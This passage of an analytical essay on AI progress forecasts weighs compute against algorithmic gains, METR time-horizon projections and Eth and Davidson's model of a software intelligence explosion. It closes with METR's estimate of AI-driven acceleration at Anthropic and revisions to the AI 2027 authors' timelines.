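The split between compute and algorithms is also uncertain. *Situational Awareness* gives them equal weight, so progress would continue at half the pace if compute stopped growing, before counting any unhobbling. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* cites a method that puts the software share anywhere from 5% to 40%. Stopping compute growth would then slow progress by a factor of 2.5 if the share is 40%, or 20 if it is 5%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that well-known estimates of training efficiency are misleading, including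 Epoch's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months.

### Whether algorithms keep improving without more compute

In his arithmetic, Eth treats compute and algorithms as separate sources of progress, but researchers use compute to test algorithms, and some algorithms help only large models. In March 2025 he had already raised the possibility that fast software progress depends on rapidly growing hardware for experiments, and he and Davidson used a lower estimate of the returns to software research when hardware is fixed.

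Eight days before Eth's thread, Epoch's newsletter published evidence on this question from Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab. In Josephson (2025), *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, he describes how his team surveyed language models since 2017 and sorted improvements by whether they helped at small scale. The team then trained a smaller, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and measured how much extra compute it would need to perform as well without each improvement.

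Three improvements that work at any scale together saved a factor of about 3.5. Josephson credits the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. He estimates that improvements of this kind, which depend on large amounts of compute, account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Researchers can miss such improvements. For example, multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, offered little benefit to the small models its inventors tested it on in 2019, but became important once models grew.

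Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though fewer projects could afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips. His own tests can't settle the matter because his team used one small model, relied on published work to classify the large-scale improvements, and left out reinforcement learning and methods that give a model more time to think.

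The evidence also concerns how much compute researchers have, rather than the growth in compute that Eth's case is about. If compute stopped growing in 2030, companies would still have far more than they had in 2025 and could look for algorithms that work at that scale. The plateau would slow their progress once they had found most of the good ones.

MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* poses a more direct problem for Eth's split. Its researchers found that most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from innovations that save a larger proportion of compute as training runs grow. Most of the other innovations they tested had small effects that did not vary with scale, and together these contributed less than 10% of the gains. Part of what Epoch counted as algorithmic progress may therefore have come from growing compute. Taken literally, a 10%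 share would leave only a thirtieth of the former pace if compute stopped growing. This is our calculation and an extreme reading, since researchers would presumably change what they worked on.

### A seven-year delay for month-long tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what happens if algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. They assume that METR's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. They also assume that algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute, and that ideas may get harder to find. Algorithmic efficiency then settles into growth at a fixed multiple of the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together,

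growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens for each 1% of extra training compute, λ measures how strongly experiments drive algorithmic progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. All three are constants, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and his co-authors compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute. They do not treat the result as decisive, because they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

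They then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under this projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the tasks AI can complete that reliably are shorter to begin with, so more of the growth in task length has to happen after the slowdown begins. The forecast also assumes that AI researchers will not speed up progress without more compute.

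Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and newer data change it a great deal. Todd reports that by September 2026 models could do three-hour tasks at 80% reliability, and that the length of task they could do was doubling every four months. At that rate, we calculate that AI would reach month-long tasks (167 working hours) after 5.8 more doublings, or about 23 months, in August 2028. The projected slowdown starts around then, so most of the seven-year delay would disappear for this milestone, though longer tasks could still be delayed.

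The faster doubling time also counts against strict proportionality. If only compute mattered, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four would require compute growth to rise from about fourfold a year to about 11-fold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows no sign of such a jump in its November 2026 data, where total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold.

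### Unhobbling and compute since 2025

Much of the speedup came from reinforcement learning, which at first supports Eth's point about unhobbling. In 2024 it used a tiny fraction of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total compute. Nesov had worried that it might mostly draw out abilities the pretrained model already had. He cited a study in which models with this training did better than their base models when given a few attempts at a problem, but worse with many. Results since then suggest that reinforcement learning had more room to improve models than he feared. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had mastered it by September 2026.

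But reinforcement learning now uses most training compute, so 80,000 Hours expects the compute spent on it to grow only as fast as the total. Eth's second reply therefore depends on some new form of unhobbling after 2030. Todd notes that a new driver of progress has appeared every year or two, but he attributes this partly to researchers having more and more compute.

Efficiency gains help somewhat. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. This measures how much work AI systems can do, not how capable they are, but more agents could still mean more research.

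Investment has also held up better than Nesov's projection required. By late September 2026, leading AI companies had annualized revenue of about $100 billion, growing 5.5-fold a year. If this growth continued for even a couple of years, companies could pay for much larger training runs, and chip production would limit them more than funding.

A search found no later post in which Eth returned to the 2030 argument, though his August 2025 thread on power laws also implies a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden drop. Whitfill and colleagues also use a power law, but they count only compute as an input, while Eth includes researchers and investment as well.

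Todd's own forecast has moved closer to Eth's position. In 2025 he described two roughly equally likely futures, transformative AI by around 2030 or a marked slowdown. In his October 2026 update, he added a "medium" scenario in which progress starts to slow but transformative AI still arrives before 2036. He gives 40% to the fast scenario, 30% to the medium one and 30% to everything else, and warns that these figures can shift by 25 percentage points from day to day. On these figures, if the fast scenario fails, transformative AI still has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035.

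## How quickly superhuman AI could follow automated AI research

Forecasts of when AI will match human researchers don't show how long it would then take to far surpass them. AGI could arrive in 2028 and need another decade to become vastly superhuman, or it could arrive in 2045 and get there within months. Eth and Tom Davidson examine this gap in their March 2025 Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They consider what would happen once AI had automated AI research, but don't estimate when that will be, beyond noting that many researchers expect it "in the coming years or decades".

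Eth and Davidson call the AI that would start this process ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". It can do every task in AI research and development, so a leading AI company could use it in place of any researcher who works remotely. They ask whether ASARA would cause a software intelligence explosion, meaning that AI progress would accelerate through software improvements while hardware stayed fixed. Software here covers everything except hardware, including algorithms, training data and the programs that let a model use tools. The assumption of fixed hardware is deliberately conservative, because companies would probably keep adding chips, which would make an explosion more likely.

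### The initial jump

Even without an explosion, ASARA would bring a large one-time increase in research labour, because training a leading model takes far more compute than running it. In early 2025, the compute used to train such a model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. They warn that the first copies might be slow. If an AI needed thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, though efficiency gains would soon reduce the thinking required. They roughly guess that software efficiency, which had been doubling about every six months, would then double every month or two.

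Some of the speed-up would come before AI research is fully automated. Once AI can do 95% of research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other 5%, which would then get 20 times as much effort as before.

### A toy model of the feedback loop

After the initial jump, two effects compete. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which all progress comes from writing papers. At first the hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers, and after the next doubling it can run four. The outcome depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for a doubling rises:

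| Papers needed, compared with the last doubling | Papers for the first three doublings | AI researchers at work | Months taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | Explosion |
| Twice as many | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times as many | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Fizzle |

In the explosion, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the total time is

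2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months

In the model, an unlimited number of doublings therefore fit into eight months, although real software would reach some limit first. In the fizzle scenario, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. Growth is steady when research gets harder exactly as fast as the workforce grows.

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson describe this balance with a single number, the returns to software R&D, or r. It is the number of times AI software capacity doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A new ability counts as a doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would. It follows that effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for capacity to double. The workforce has also doubled since the last time, so

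time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter, while if r is below 1, they get longer. Eth's later argument for steady exponential progress uses the same kind of power law, but its inputs grow at a steady rate. Here AI supplies the research effort, so the input grows faster whenever AI improves faster.

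If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this might be similar to how much leading AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, including gains from better hardware and higher spending. Even a fizzle could therefore bring another year of progress at about that pace, starting from AI that could already do all AI research. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next ones take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series would finish in under three months.

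### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before ASARA exists by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. Eth and Davidson based their estimate of software progress mainly on two figures for language models. Training efficiency had doubled about every eight months, but this figure excludes improvements made after the main training run. The cost of running a model of a given ability had halved about every 3.6 months, but this figure includes some savings from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. As a compromise, they assumed that software efficiency doubled about every six months.

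The best estimate of r came from computer vision, where Epoch AI compared efficiency gains in image recognition with the number of people publishing in the field. The median was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson gave these less weight because those areas have less in common with leading AI systems. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models as for vision.

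These figures mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. Eth and Davidson thought that each omission might justify doubling r, and put their best guess at 1 to 4. They then cut it to 0.5 to 2 because, with fixed hardware, researchers would lose the chance they had in the past to look for easy improvements each time more compute became available.

The conclusion depends on the adjustments as much as on the data. Halving the computer vision estimate to account for fixed hardware gives 0.7, which implies a fizzle. Also raising it once for the omitted improvements brings it back to 1.4, which implies an explosion. All of these adjustments are rough judgements, so the evidence doesn't establish whether the true value is above or below 1.

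### Experiments and training time

Eth and Davidson consider two main objections. The first is that automated researchers would need compute to test their ideas, so millions of them would have to share the same chips. They reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute experiments need. If research labour became abundant while compute did not, researchers would also favour methods that need more thought and less computing, such as better prompts and tools. Eth and Davidson concede that these workarounds could still slow progress considerably. Later evidence that many important algorithms work only at large scale strengthens this objection.

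The second objection is that training a new model can take months, which limits how many generations of AI fit into a year. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, and can use efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the last, the total time for any number of runs stays under 20 months, or under eight months if each takes 75% as long.

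A developer that uses efficiency gains to shorten training has less left for improving capability. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. They cite Davidson's estimate that training time would make the period from ASARA to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

### What Eth and Davidson concluded

They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and human choices don't prevent it, "though we can't be confident either way". In a footnote, they put the probability between 30% and 60%, though they hesitated to give numbers because they didn't want readers to attach too much importance to them. This range is conditional on ASARA and doesn't estimate when ASARA will arrive. In his thread about the report, Eth wrote that the question "could go either way", but that an explosion could produce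 "radically superhuman AI systems within months" of automating AI research.

Eth and Davidson nevertheless think an explosion is more likely if automation comes sooner. Returns to software research can't stay high forever, because a fixed amount of hardware can support only so much intelligence. If ASARA arrives early, software is likely to be further from that limit, and recent values of r are a better guide to what follows. They see no reason to expect the limit to be just above human level. Humans are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, and training ASARA will probably take far more computation than a human brain does by adulthood, which suggests that AI could learn much more efficiently.

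### How large an explosion could be

Five months later, Davidson continued this work without Eth. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated software progress after a company deploys ASARA, with compute fixed and no pauses for safety or legal checks. They varied three inputs:

- The initial speed-up in software progress ranged from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
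- r started between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fell as software approached its limits.
- Software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching those limits, which they equate to between six and 16 years of recent AI progress.

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3. They attributed half of recent progress to software, so three years' total progress through software alone would require six years' worth of software progress. They did not expect progress to become 30 times faster without a major change in how AI works. They wrote that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted".

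This model assumes that extra AI researchers always speed up progress, even when compute for experiments is fixed. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the model assumes, the available compute could cap progress, no matter how many AI researchers there were. This is hard to settle with historical data because researcher numbers and compute grew at the same time.

Ho and Whitfill make the broadest criticism in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, arguing that the debate rests on "data and assumptions that are shakier than most people realize" and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. This applies to Eth's report too, since it and the later paper both rely heavily on the same Epoch estimates of r. The criticism doesn't show that r is below 1, but it is a reason to take the authors' uncertainty seriously. A reader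 commenting on the LessWrong version of Davidson and Houlden's paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, worried that people would mistake its formal presentation for evidence that the forecasts were well founded.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Eth and Davidson recommended that companies measure how much AI speeds up their research and share the results with trusted outsiders. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic came close to this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's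 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and automation to be a plausible cause. She noted that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, would lead to superintelligence within a year.

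These findings support Eth and Davidson's prediction that progress would speed up before full automation. They don't measure r under the conditions in the report, because Anthropic still employed human researchers and its compute was still growing. The speed-up also hadn't reached the level at which Eth and Davidson suggested special precautions. Their example was five times the recent pace of software progress. The *AI 2027* team calculates that METR's figures imply AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. If software normally accounts for half of progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, we calculate that AI was speeding up software progress by a factor of about 2.4.

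### Eth's comment on *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published a week after Eth and Davidson's report, is a detailed scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion. AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The scenario then has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown". Using their own model, Davidson and Houlden very roughly estimated a 20% chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and colleagues' median forecast.

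On 19 April 2025, Eth agreed on Bluesky that the scenario's pause was necessary for survival, but said many readers had missed that it worked only because it was "~perfectly timed - after ~AGI but before ASI" (artificial superintelligence). With an earlier pause, he wrote, America would have lost its lead "for nothing and we would have all died".

Eth was explaining the scenario's logic, not endorsing its dates or claiming that any early pause would fail in reality. But his comment shows why the length of the gap between AGI and superintelligence matters, since a pause can come between them only if people have time to recognise AGI and act before superintelligence arrives. He and Davidson add in their report that stopping hardware growth at that point might not be enough, because even a fizzle could produce about a year's worth of progress at the usual pace. A search found no other comment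 from Eth on *AI 2027* or on its authors' later forecasts.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* have changed their forecasts

When the scenario came out, its dates were earlier than its authors' median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the project began in summer 2024 but had moved to 2028 by publication. The authors kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year.

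Their forecasts later lengthened and then shortened. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was early 2032. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

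In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly. Adding retraining time to their model, a delay Eth and Davidson had already considered, made the fastest intelligence explosions less likely.

METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted a much larger change. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This milestone is close to ASARA, since a company that reached it would prefer AI alone to a team of the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding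 up progress by 1.7 times in November.

Because METR's report was the largest single influence on this forecast, the forecast is also sensitive to METR's uncertainty. If the lower estimate of 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, we calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.
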